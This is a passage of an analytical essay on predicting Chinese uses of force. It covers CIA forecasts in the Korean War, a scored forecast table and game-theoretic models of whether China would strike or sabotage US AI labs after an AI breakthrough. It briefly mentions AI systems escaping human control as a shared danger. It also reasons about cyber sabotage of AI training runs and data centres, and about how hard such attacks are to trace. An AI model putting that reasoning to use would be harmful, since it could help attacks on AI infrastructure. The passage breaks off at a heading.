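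The pattern roughly fits her theory. China used its navy against rival claimants in the mid-1990s, when the Americans had just left their base in the Philippines. It held back from 2000 to 2006, when it wanted a free trade area with Southeast Asia and faced fewer challenges. It has coerced its neighbours much more since 2007, but in her data always by non-military means, such as banning Philippine bananas or ramming Vietnamese vessels with law enforcement ships. Chinese analysts told her it did this to "kill the chicken to scare the monkey", meaning to punish one claimant as a warning to the others.

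This is good evidence against the idea that a stronger China automatically uses its armed forces. But Zhang left the artificial islands out of her test because China was not responding to another claimant when it built them. She also counts the coast guard as civilian, even though China put it under the armed police in 2018. The destroyer in the 2025 collision suggests that civilian and military coercion are becoming harder to tell apart.

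Her theory fits the later dispute with Japan fairly well. Japan is another American ally, and Beijing put pressure on it mostly through tourism and trade. Galwan was a military clash, but one explanation for it would also apply to an earlier leader. In 2019 India had finished a road to a remote airfield near the disputed border, the kind of local change that Fravel thinks makes China more willing to fight. The increase in exercises around Taiwan is the hardest part of the record to explain without some change in policy, though China has not attacked the island and has fought no large war since 1979.

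### Would a peaking China gamble?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising power is most dangerous when its rise is about to end. Their examples include Germany before the First World War and Japan before it attacked the United States. They estimate that between 2020 and 2035 China will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million old people. In their view, Beijing could attack while it still has a chance of getting what it wants.

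In its 2025 argument about China's closing window, FPRI also invokes what the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke call "gambling for resurrection". A leader who expects to lose power anyway may take a desperate risk, because failure would leave him little worse off. FPRI thinks Xi's age and purges make such a gamble more likely.

China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* replies that China would behave like a peaking power only if its leaders believed it was at its peak, and that no public evidence shows they do. It accepts that China is in trouble, with growth down from about 10% a year in 2009–2012 to around 5%. But in March 2024 Xi told American executives that China had not collapsed as predicted, and would not "peak" now. Chinese officials and scholars also say in private that the United States is declining.

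Xi's public confidence is weak evidence of what he believes, because he would be unlikely to tell foreign investors that China's best days were over. The private conversations are more useful, although Chinese officials know which opinions are safe to express to an American. FPRI has little direct evidence that Xi is pessimistic. It relies mainly on a white paper that puts security ahead of growth, and on Beijing's decision to send a little-known admiral to a Singapore conference in place of its defence minister. FPRI also says the party thrives in a crisis but not in a war, which would give Xi a reason to create crises but stop short of fighting.

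Chubb's data also count against the gambling argument. The last year in which he found no new or intensified Chinese action was 1990, when growth had slumped to around 4% soon after the Tiananmen crackdown. China was also fairly quiet at sea during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. More recently, the exercises around Taiwan have multiplied while the economy has slowed. Beijing's anger at Taiwan's president may explain that better than the economy does, but it is no longer clear that China acts more quietly when its economy is weak.

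### One man and a purged army

The purges have been going on for years. China Leadership Monitor reports that Xi lectured his commanders on "deep-seated problems" in June 2024, after nine senior figures had been removed, including two former defence ministers and a former head of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including the commander of the region facing Taiwan and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

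Zhang Shengmin, an investigator, has been the only general left on the Central Military Commission since January 2026, and he is not well placed to tell Xi that a plan won't work. In October 1950 Mao's colleagues stopped him, at least for a few days, from promising Stalin an army. It is hard to imagine anyone in Beijing restraining Xi in that way. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready, whether or not they are.

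But Xi has evidence that such reports can be false, since he promoted many of the men he later purged. Their replacements need time to learn their jobs, and an invasion of Taiwan would require them to coordinate ships, aircraft, missiles and landing troops on the first day. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the two generals under investigation since January, both fought against Vietnam, so the commission has lost its combat veterans. Deng invaded Vietnam even though he knew his army was out of practice, but he chose a much weaker opponent across a land border.

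The purges therefore probably make a large, planned war less likely for a few years. They do less to prevent smaller acts, because a cyberattack or a ramming at sea needs far fewer reliable commanders. If the new generals prove competent, this restraint will fade, but Xi will still lack honest advice.

Shared leadership has its own dangers. The most assertive year in Chubb's data, 2012, was also a year of open struggle at the top of the party, which he thinks may have made China more assertive for a time. A leader with no serious rivals can back down more easily, because nobody can use the retreat against him.

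### What is the older record worth?

Between 1989 and 2012, leaving aside the quiet seizure of Mischief Reef, China had one major military confrontation, when it fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. One confrontation in 24 years implies about 0.6 in Xi's fourteen years. If confrontations are independent and happen at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about 44%, so Galwan alone does not suggest a change. But if the 1995 and 1996 missile launches count, the 2022 launches should too, and the chance of two or more confrontations is only about 12%. Counting every later exercise separately would make a change look almost certain, though those exercises are probably all part of one policy. All these estimates also depend on an earlier rate based on a single case.

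A forecaster can average the two views, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pre-2012 record implied a 2% chance that China would use force in some future crisis, and that the chance would be 10% if Xi had changed China's appetite for risk. Someone who thought both views equally likely should estimate 6%, so even an unproven change would triple the old base rate.

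Even if Xi has broken with his predecessors' approach to risk, some of the older evidence would still be useful, because the danger of fighting a nuclear-armed United States does not depend on who leads China. But the record of restraint under Jiang and Hu, who had to share power, would lose most of its value. The decisions of Mao and Deng might then be better guides to how one dominant leader behaves, although Xi, unlike them, has never been to war. His main military experience before he rose to high office was three years as secretary to a senior defence official.

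### What would separate the two views

More patrols, sanctions and exercises would not settle the question, because both views predict them. We would learn much more if China deliberately killed an American ally's sailors or seized a place held by another government's troops, such as the Philippine outpost on Second Thomas Shoal. Mischief Reef, the last disputed feature China had occupied in the South China Sea when Chubb wrote, was empty when China took it in 1994. An attack on an occupied feature would be strong evidence of a break with past behavior, especially if China's position in that dispute had not recently weakened.

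A severe recession in China would test Brands and Beckley's peaking argument. The argument would look weaker if Beijing became quieter abroad, as it did in 1990, and considerably stronger if Beijing started new confrontations that its rivals had done little to provoke.

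## How well have Western analysts predicted Chinese uses of force?

The accuracy of earlier forecasts about China is one guide to how far to trust a forecast about Xi. The best-documented ones date from the autumn of 1950, when the CIA had to advise President Truman on whether China would enter the Korean War. The United States has declassified most of these estimates, so historians can compare what analysts wrote each week with what Chinese leaders were doing.

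### The October forecast

A week before the Inchon landing, CIA analysts reported about 400,000 Chinese troops near the Korean border or moving towards it. They accepted that China could intervene and that its propaganda might be preparation for this. But they expected open war to have "momentous repercussions", so they thought China was more likely to slip "Manchurian volunteers" into North Korean units. On September 20 they added that Chinese forces were unlikely to fight south of the 38th parallel. These forecasts appear in a secret CIA review of its own reporting (CIA, 1955). In early October the CIA (1950) examined a speech by Zhou Enlai that some people took as a threat to occupy North Korea, and judged that he had "less drastic actions" in mind.

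Truman then asked for a full assessment, which the CIA delivered on October 12 in *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950). The intelligence staffs of the State Department, army, navy and air force endorsed it. The analysts thought that by fighting, China could gain prestige, keep a Western-style democracy off its border and protect its supply of electricity from the Yalu. But they thought war with the United States would endanger the regime, deny it a seat at the United Nations and make it more dependent on Moscow. They also judged that the best moment to intervene had passed and that secret aid offered most of the same benefits. They concluded that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war, but Chinese armies began crossing the Yalu a week later.

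Yet the forecast briefly matched Chinese policy, because Mao agreed on October 12 to stay out and did not reverse that decision until the next day.

The dates also weaken a common criticism. In *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, Rose (2001) faults intelligence chiefs for not warning Truman and MacArthur, who met on Wake Island on October 15, that three Chinese armies had just entered Korea. But if the main force crossed on October 19, as later research indicates, those armies had not yet entered Korea when the two men met. In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton (2002), who worked on the subject at the time, calls Rose's article an injustice to the analysts, including those who were wrong.

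### Troops in plain sight

The analysts had much less excuse in November. About 180,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea by the end of October and 300,000 by mid-November, according to Eliot Cohen's *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (1988). Cohen read the daily reports of MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo and the papers from Washington, and found that Tokyo and Washington had failed in different ways.

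The CIA and MacArthur both badly underestimated the number of Chinese troops in Korea. On October 28 the CIA (1950) still considered it unconfirmed that any organised Chinese units were there. It estimated 15,000 to 20,000 troops on November 1 and 30,000 to 40,000 a week later. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* reports that on November 24 MacArthur told the American ambassador in Seoul that there were only 25,000, although his own staff expected to meet between 70,000 and 100,000.

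The staff in Tokyo had tracked the Chinese troops still in Manchuria much better. They followed the growth of the regular force there from 116,000 in July to more than 415,000 in early November, but lost track of the soldiers who crossed the river. The Chinese hid from aircraft in Korean villages, and units smaller than a regiment had no radios for the Americans to intercept. The US Air Force mostly photographed targets for its bombers, so the army in western Korea usually received no more than three or four photographic reports a day.

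Chinese prisoners gave accurate information, but MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, questioned sixteen of them on October 30 and decided they were stragglers. China had also given its "volunteers" special unit names. As a result, *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), the CIA's joint estimate of November 8, mistook whole Chinese divisions for makeshift ones formed by taking about one battalion from each of many divisions. But American codebreakers had intercepted a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which army analysts thought would supply thirty divisions, the same number that Cohen counts in Korea by mid-November.

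Washington's main mistake was about China's aims. On November 1, 1950, the CIA's director told Truman that China mainly wanted a protective strip south of the Yalu, largely to guard the power plants there. Cohen sees little evidence for this theory, which is slightly harsh because Mao had mentioned Manchuria's electricity in his telegram of October 13. But Mao was planning for much more than protecting the power plants. On November 24, the day before China attacked, the intelligence agencies predicted that it would hold its positions in Korea, build up its army in Manchuria and try to get the UN out by "intimidation and diplomatic means".

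MacArthur rejected the power-plant theory. In a November 15 forecast reproduced by Korean War Online, his intelligence staff listed an offensive as the enemy's most likely next move. But they treated the Chinese army as a larger, worse-equipped version of the North Korean one. A North Korean division needed more than 200 tons of supplies a day, and American bombing had cut deliveries to as little as a tenth of that. A Chinese division, which had few heavy weapons and relied on slipping around opposing positions at night, could fight on 40 to 50 tons. MacArthur had told Truman that if the Chinese tried to reach Pyongyang there would be "the greatest slaughter". By late November his staff expected the Chinese to defend stubbornly and then withdraw.

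Cohen concludes that the analysts had enough information but reasoned badly from it. This is convincing for November but less so for October, when Mao himself kept changing his mind.

### Scoring the forecasts

India made a similar mistake before the 1962 war. In November 1961 the head of its Intelligence Bureau, B. N. Mullik, advised Nehru's government that China would not use force against new Indian posts even where it could. India's military intelligence had earlier warned that China would fight for land it held.

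In 1979 Washington correctly expected China to attack Vietnam, but only because Deng had said it would. Hanoi did not believe his threats. In January 1996 Chas Freeman, a former American diplomat and defence official, told the White House that Chinese officers had described a plan to fire one missile a day at Taiwan for thirty days. China did fire missiles that March, but into the sea, after announcing the dates. Freeman was passing on a threat rather than making a prediction, so his warning was a false alarm only to someone who took the threat literally.

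| Date | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 20, 1950 | CIA: "doubtful" that Chinese forces will fight south of the 38th parallel | They took Seoul in January 1951 | Miss |
| Oct 12, 1950 | CIA: full intervention in Korea "not probable in 1950" | Chinese armies crossed a week later | Miss |
| Oct 12, 1950 | CIA: invasion of Taiwan "will not be attempted" in 1950 | No invasion | Correct |
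| Oct 12, 1950 | CIA: open invasion of Indochina "improbable in 1950" | No invasion | Correct |
| Nov 1, 1950 | Edmund Clubb, State Department: large-scale intervention in Korea likely | Major offensive on November 25 | Hit |
| Nov 15, 1950 | MacArthur's staff: an offensive is the likeliest next move | Major offensive on November 25 | Hit, later abandoned |
| Nov 24, 1950 | Joint US estimate: China will hold its positions and use diplomacy | Major offensive the next night | Miss |
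| Nov 1961 | India's Intelligence Bureau: no force against new posts | China attacked in October 1962 | Miss |
| Early 1979 | Vietnam's leaders: a socialist neighbour will not invade | China invaded in February | Miss |
| Early 1979 | Washington: China will attack Vietnam | China invaded in February | Hit, but Deng had said so |
| Jan 1996 | Freeman's warning: a missile a day for thirty days | Missile tests at sea | False alarm, if taken literally |
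| March 2021 | Admiral Davidson: threat to Taiwan within six years | No invasion so far | Open |

The table omits the Zhenbao ambush of 1969 and the Galwan fighting of 2020 because neither has a dated forecast to score. Both shocked the other side, but that doesn't show whether analysts had put the chance at 1% or 30%.

Eleven of these forecasts can now be checked against events. Five missed a use of force, three correctly predicted one, two correctly predicted that there would be none, and one was a false alarm. But seven of the eleven concern the same few months of 1950, and all eleven cover only four separate crises. Coin tosses would get all four right about 6% of the time, so even a perfect record would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

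The selection of cases also makes the analysts' record look worse than it is. Historians study the surprises, and hardly anyone checks the many reports that correctly predicted a quiet year. Going by Godwin and Miller's ten cases and Galwan, China began a new use of force in eleven of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. A forecaster who predicted every January that China would not do so would have been right about 86% of the time but would have failed to predict any of the wars.

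The wording also makes the forecasts hard to judge. If "not probable" meant a 20% chance, and the three dangers the CIA assessed on October 12 were independent, there was about a 49% chance that at least one would occur. One miss in three therefore doesn't show that the analysts were badly calibrated. Their later mistakes about Chinese troops already in Korea are much harder to defend.

### Why sensible arguments failed

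The usual explanation for the failure to predict China's intervention in Korea is mirror-imaging, which means that analysts judged what Beijing would do largely by what seemed prudent to them. In September 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness", and from an American point of view it probably was. The CIA's reasoning about a UN seat and the dangers of war had the same flaw.

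The analysts' October list of reasons for China to intervene did include keeping a hostile state off its border, which was one of Mao's main concerns. They gave it too little weight, but so did most of Mao's colleagues at first. Mirror-imaging therefore explains less of the analysts' error than it seems to, since an analyst who reasoned exactly like the average Politburo member would also have predicted in early October that China would stay out.

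American analysts made a more damaging mistake in assuming that China would not enter the war in force without Soviet approval, and that Moscow would refuse because it feared a world war. They were roughly right about Stalin's caution, but Mao made the final decision. Rose adds that scholars who might have explained this were afraid to speak, because Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies were accusing people of communist sympathies and looking for someone to blame for "losing" China.

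The analysts also considered too few possibilities. They thought China would either help North Korea secretly or fight openly and set off a world war. By the CIA's own later account, they never foresaw that China could send whole armies, call them volunteers and rely on both sides to accept the fiction. This mistake may be the most useful lesson of the Korean case for forecasters, because more information about troop numbers would not have corrected it.

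Psychologists have proposed more general causes, such as interpreting new evidence to fit existing beliefs. Ovodenko (2007) tested such theories against the American record of 1950 and found that they worked unevenly. He thinks only more archival research can show which of them fits.

Analysts repeatedly mistook Chinese delays for decisions not to fight. China did not send its army into Korea after the Inchon landing or as soon as American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and each time the CIA became more confident that it never would. When Chinese forces broke off their first attacks in early November, American commanders concluded that they had beaten them. Indian leaders drew a similar conclusion when Chinese soldiers withdrew from the first new posts. Brookings notes that in 1962 China repeated its Korean pattern of attacking, halting and attacking again. An Indian planner who remembered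 Korea would have used the three-week lull to prepare for a second offensive.

Analysts had good reasons to discount some warnings. Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan gave the Americans the best intelligence about Beijing's plans in 1950, but they wanted the United States to fight the Communists, and some of what they passed on seemed to be MacArthur's own information coming back to him. Analysts had no easy way of knowing that a source that always predicted war was right this time. Clubb's warning deserved more attention. He cited the campaign inside China to prepare people for war, which the Defense Department did not think was happening.

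After the defeat, Washington overestimated China instead. In late December the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that China appeared able to force his army out of Korea. The November estimate had been more accurate on this point. It said that China could not drive the UN off the peninsula but could push it back into "prolonged and inconclusive operations", which is roughly what happened until 1953.

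### Whether and when

The CIA always told Truman that China could intervene in Korea, but never told him when to expect an attack. The CIA historian Laurie, quoted by LAist, describes this as strategic guidance without "tactical" warning. This only partly excuses the agency, because it also predicted that China wouldn't intervene, arguing that China had missed its best moment. Cohen thinks China delayed because the North Korean collapse had caught it off guard and it needed time to respond.

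China's public warnings are better evidence of whether it might fight than of when. Godwin and Miller describe a regular sequence in which Beijing moves from official protests to authoritative press articles and then to statements by its leaders, with increasingly explicit threats. Beijing followed this sequence before fighting in 1950, 1962, 1969 and 1979, but also over Taiwan in 1991, 1999 and 2003–04, when it did not use force. An analyst who predicted an attack each time would have been wrong about Taiwan, although the threats may have helped prevent what Beijing was objecting to.

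The time between warning and attack also varied, from sixteen days in 1950 to about five months in 1962.

### Taiwan by 2027

The best-known forecast still open began with Admiral Philip Davidson, who told a Senate committee in March 2021, while commanding American forces in the Indo-Pacific, that the Chinese threat to Taiwan would be manifest "in the next six years". Journalists and politicians soon turned this into a date for an invasion. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

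The agencies have therefore been more careful than many of the people who repeat the date. This fits an argument in the Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* that leaders can exaggerate a danger even when their own agencies describe it fairly accurately. The institute thinks exaggeration can be at least as harmful as complacency, because each side's reaction to an inflated threat further alarms the other.

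Davidson's six years end in March 2027. If they pass without a war, that will not prove that the danger he described was imaginary, though many people will call his statement a false alarm. The agencies' 2026 judgement is easier to test, but it describes what Chinese leaders plan now, and plans can change quickly. In October 1950, Mao dropped his plan to stay out of the Korean War after one day. China could not invade Taiwan that soon after a change of mind, because it would first have to assemble ships and landing troops on a scale that would be very hard to hide. A blockade or a missile strike would give much less warning.

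## Do lessons from border wars carry over to a rival's AI breakthrough?

American officials learned from their failure to predict China's entry into Korea. When they were deciding in 1965 how to fight in Vietnam, many thought of it as a second Korea. Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that this comparison made them think American troops could stop a communist takeover, but also reminded them that China might enter the war if they pushed too hard. Khong thinks the fear of China helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson increased the bombing gradually, although some of his generals wanted to hit North Vietnam much harder from the start.

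Johnson had good reason to worry about China, but South Vietnam was not much like South Korea. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and soldiers willing to fight when it was openly invaded, whereas South Vietnam faced mainly a rebellion. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong draws on psychology to explain why, arguing that people tend to pick a past event for comparison because it looks similar on the surface and then interpret new facts to fit it.

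Richard Neustadt and Ernest May suggest a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to write down how the past case resembles the present one, and how it differs, before asking what to do. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. Officials remembered the 1918 influenza, which had killed tens of millions of people, and the government vaccinated about 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. Russell Alexander, a doctor on the advisory panel, had asked what new evidence would change the plan, but hardly anyone took it up.

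Analysts could easily make the same mistake with China's border wars. These involved the same country, the same ruling party and leaders who felt threatened, so on the surface they look like a good guide to how Beijing would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough. This table is the kind of list that Neustadt and May recommend.

| Feature | Korea, India and Vietnam | An American AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
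| Visibility of the trigger | Armies crossed lines and built posts that China could see | Progress happens inside companies, which may hide or exaggerate it |
| Disputed land | Central in 1962, minor in 1979, absent in 1950 | None, unless the crisis spreads to Taiwan |
| Local superiority | China had more soldiers at the front in all three | None in North America, but considerable near Taiwan |
| Chance that force stops the shift | Good for a valley or a buffer zone, poor for Vietnam's hold on Cambodia | Poor for an open attack, unclear for sabotage |
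| Control over when to stop | China ended the wars of 1962 and 1979 itself, but not Korea | Washington would decide whether to go on fighting |
| Nuclear risk | Serious in 1950, indirect in 1979, small in 1962 | Very high after an open attack |
| Certainty about what is at stake | Leaders could see most of it on a map | Nobody knows how much power the system will give |

The Korean War is the closest match. China fought the United States there without claiming any land, and Mao accepted a real risk of nuclear attack. But the Americans were marching toward his border, and he could stop them by putting an army in the way.

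Land also differs from technology because nobody can copy it. When India held a valley, China could get it only by bargaining or fighting. If an American company builds a powerful AI system, Chinese companies can try to build their own, and Chinese spies can try to steal the original. Beijing therefore has options in an AI race, besides bargaining and fighting, that it did not have in the Himalayas.

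### What would a strike have to achieve?

The earlier model of a declining state, here China, can illustrate how much these differences matter, but nobody has measured any of its numbers. As before, p and p′ are China's chances of winning a prize worth 1 by fighting now or later, c is its losses from war, and d is the weight its leaders give the future.

The original version assumed that attacking now would settle the matter. Suppose instead that a strike stops the shift in power only with chance s. If it works, China keeps its present chance of winning, p. If it fails, China is left with p′. The strike is then worth:

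s × p + (1 − s) × p′ − c

Waiting is still worth (1 − d) + d × max(p′ − c, 0). With p = 0.5, p′ = 0.1, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.1, and the strike is better only if s is above 0.25. If c is 0.3, s must be above 0.75. If c is 0.4, the strike is never better than waiting, and is only as good if it is certain to succeed.

Experts disagree about s. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks it is low, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage or destroy, but accepts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American companies might keep going in hardened underground data centres or by spreading a training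 run over many sites. The value of s may therefore fall over time, especially if China starts with small attacks that give the Americans a reason to disperse.

A strike would also achieve less once a model is finished. A model's weights are files, and a company can keep copies in many places, so destroying one building would not destroy the model. A strike would do more damage during training, but at that stage neither side knows what the system will be able to do. Chinese leaders would have to choose between acting early on a guess and acting later with less chance of success.

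The size of the American lead affects both s and p′. The forecasts for Claude Mythos implied a lead of less than a year. A six-month delay could close much of that gap but would do little to reduce a five-year lead. Sabotage would therefore work best when China was close behind, but that is also when it would have the least reason to take the risk.

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises c. Suppose a nuclear war would harm China ten times as much as losing what it was trying to protect. A 4% chance of such a war would then add 0.4 to c, and an open strike would never be worthwhile.

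### Would falling behind leave China helpless?

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that a China too weak to fight would end up with nothing. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems the model follows, thinks this is wrong for a country with nuclear weapons. He makes his argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

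To cancel China's nuclear deterrent, an American AI system would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon adds that China could respond with decoys or by keeping its command systems off outside networks. A colleague suggested to him that China could even put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far from the sea. If American missile defences became very good, China could try to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into the United States in advance.

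Fearon's best example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same logic, the United States still could not safely conquer China even if AI made the American economy grow explosively. China could also resist threats on the matters it cared about most by raising the risk of nuclear war.

In the model, this means China would keep something even if it fell far behind. The last column of this table assumes that China's nuclear weapons guarantee it 0.3 of the prize later, whether it waits or strikes and fails.

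| Cost of the strike, c | Chance of success needed if China is otherwise left with nothing | Chance needed if nuclear weapons guarantee it 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 50% | Never pays |
| 0.3 | 75% | Never pays |
| 0.4 | Never pays | Never pays |

If Fearon is right and Chinese leaders agree with him, an attack makes little sense even if China would lose fairly little by it. His argument is most convincing about invasion. Chinese leaders could also worry about losing markets and allies, or about an AI-driven influence campaign against the party, and nuclear weapons are not much use against those.

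Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He points out that Washington and Moscow had years to develop the ideas and habits that kept the Cold War fairly stable, while an AI race could change within weeks or months. His worry about speed is reasonable, but he offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing now thinks this way. Chinese analysts did fear for their deterrent when they wrote about American plans for prompt global strike, and most of their proposals were for countermeasures.

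### Who would be most likely to attack?

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

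Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their four-part framework. Leaders would consider what kind of shift in power they expected, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether conflict with the rival was inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last. The first three parts correspond roughly to p′, s and c in the model. The fourth could matter a great deal in Beijing, because a leader who thinks war is coming regardless gives up less by starting it.

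A country with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a country trying to catch up, because it would know what it was protecting and could use the system to plan an attack and defend itself against retaliation. The country behind would be guessing about the threat and attacking with weaker tools.

This finding means that some of the danger comes from Washington. If the United States got AGI first, it might be tempted to sabotage China's programme to stay ahead. Chinese leaders who expected this could attack preemptively. The 1962 war was partly preemptive, so it is more relevant to this case than to an attack on a laboratory.

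Karl Mueller, also of RAND, stresses that AI would lead to war only if it made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he notes that desperate states have sometimes started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel similarly desperate. But Japan attacked after the United States had cut off most of its oil, which is more like the American chip controls than a laboratory breakthrough. The United States also had no nuclear weapons then.

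Mueller gives two reasons why Beijing might not want to attack. It may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to use faster than they do. Wrecking American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control a private company's system.

Uncertainty doesn't clearly favour either peace or war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a longer paper by Mueller, says that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a vague danger. China's border wars can't show which effect is stronger, because its leaders knew fairly well what they would lose if they did nothing. China's responses to American technology are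 better evidence, and in those cases it mostly funded research and new weapons.

### What the game models assume

RAND has also published two mathematical models of the AGI race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose simultaneously between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country receives a payoff for developing AGI, and the other receives a separate payoff for adopting it later. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries tend to hurry, even when both would be better off at the normal pace. The countries can't attack each other in the model, so it can explain why a race might be hard to stop but can't predict whether the race would end in violence.

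In the simplest game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Stability improves somewhat when both countries also face growing shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI or systems that escape human control, because cooperation can then become worthwhile.

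Root's result depends on the payoffs he gives the players, and nothing in Beijing's behaviour so far confirms them. There is no public evidence that either government has sabotaged the other's AI development, and they are holding talks about it. The real payoffs may be less harsh than the model's, or any sabotage may have stayed secret.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could make the AI race safer. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every government could foresee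 this, none would try for a monopoly.

Mazarr objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI improves in many steps and unevenly across fields, so intelligence agencies are unlikely to find one moment that would justify a war. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might strike over a misunderstanding. The Cold War comparison also seems backwards to him. Nuclear deterrence worked because each superpower could still retaliate after being hit, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would be constantly ready to strike first.

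Delaney answers part of this. He notes that NATO has never told Russia exactly which incursions would lead it to shoot down an aircraft, and that the uncertainty still deters Moscow. China could also start with cyberattacks and escalate gradually, so that Washington learned where the limits were before anyone used missiles. This would work better if American officials could tell a deliberate warning from a failed attempt to do serious damage.

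Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply a 42% chance that China attacks and causes such a delay, and about a 25% chance that it does so and the United States backs down.

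That is a high number for something China has never openly done, but Delaney's count includes cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage. He thinks each more violent option, from assassinating researchers to missile strikes, is much less likely than those. The 70% is also doubtful, because he admits that many influential people in China don't expect today's kind of AI to lead to superintelligence. Mazarr says that most reports describe Chinese officials as expecting a gradual competition, with no decisive defeat approaching. The 25% is best read as Delaney's informed guess about what China would do if its leaders came to see AI as he does.

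Washington can also lower s without threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI companies and their suppliers more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Their goal is to prepare the United States for whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

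### The best case for using the old wars

Fear of permanent decline is one reason to think the border wars are still a good guide. In 1950 British assurances about the Yalu did not stop Mao from worrying about what the Americans could do there later. An American promise not to misuse an AI breakthrough would leave Beijing with the same worry. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to replace them with systems that would. But he doubts that Washington would limit itself this way, and Beijing would have trouble checking whether it had.

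This argument is strong on motive and fits Christensen's theory of windows. But that motive led to war in 1950, when China had an army in place that could address the problem.

Cyber sabotage might give China that means again. Suppose China would lose 0.4 in an open war, and sabotage has a chance q of leading to war but otherwise does China almost no harm. The expected loss from sabotage is then 0.4q. With the other numbers from the first version of the model, sabotage is worthwhile whenever s is greater than q. A hack with a one-in-five chance of stopping the American advance would be worth trying if Chinese leaders put the chance of war below one in five, even though an open attack would never be worth it. Sabotage is even more attractive than this result suggests, because the model assumes that a country that strikes gives up everything it has now, while an undetected saboteur gives up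 nothing.

China may already have some of the access it would need. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. Brundage cites RAND research finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers.

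PLA specialists also seem to think cyberattacks are very hard to trace, so their estimate of q may be too low. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Corrupting a training run might delay an American company by a few weeks, while a power cut severe enough to stop several large data centres for months would be hard to pass off as an accident. The hackers would also risk losing access that they could otherwise use to steal the model.

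### Taiwan's chips

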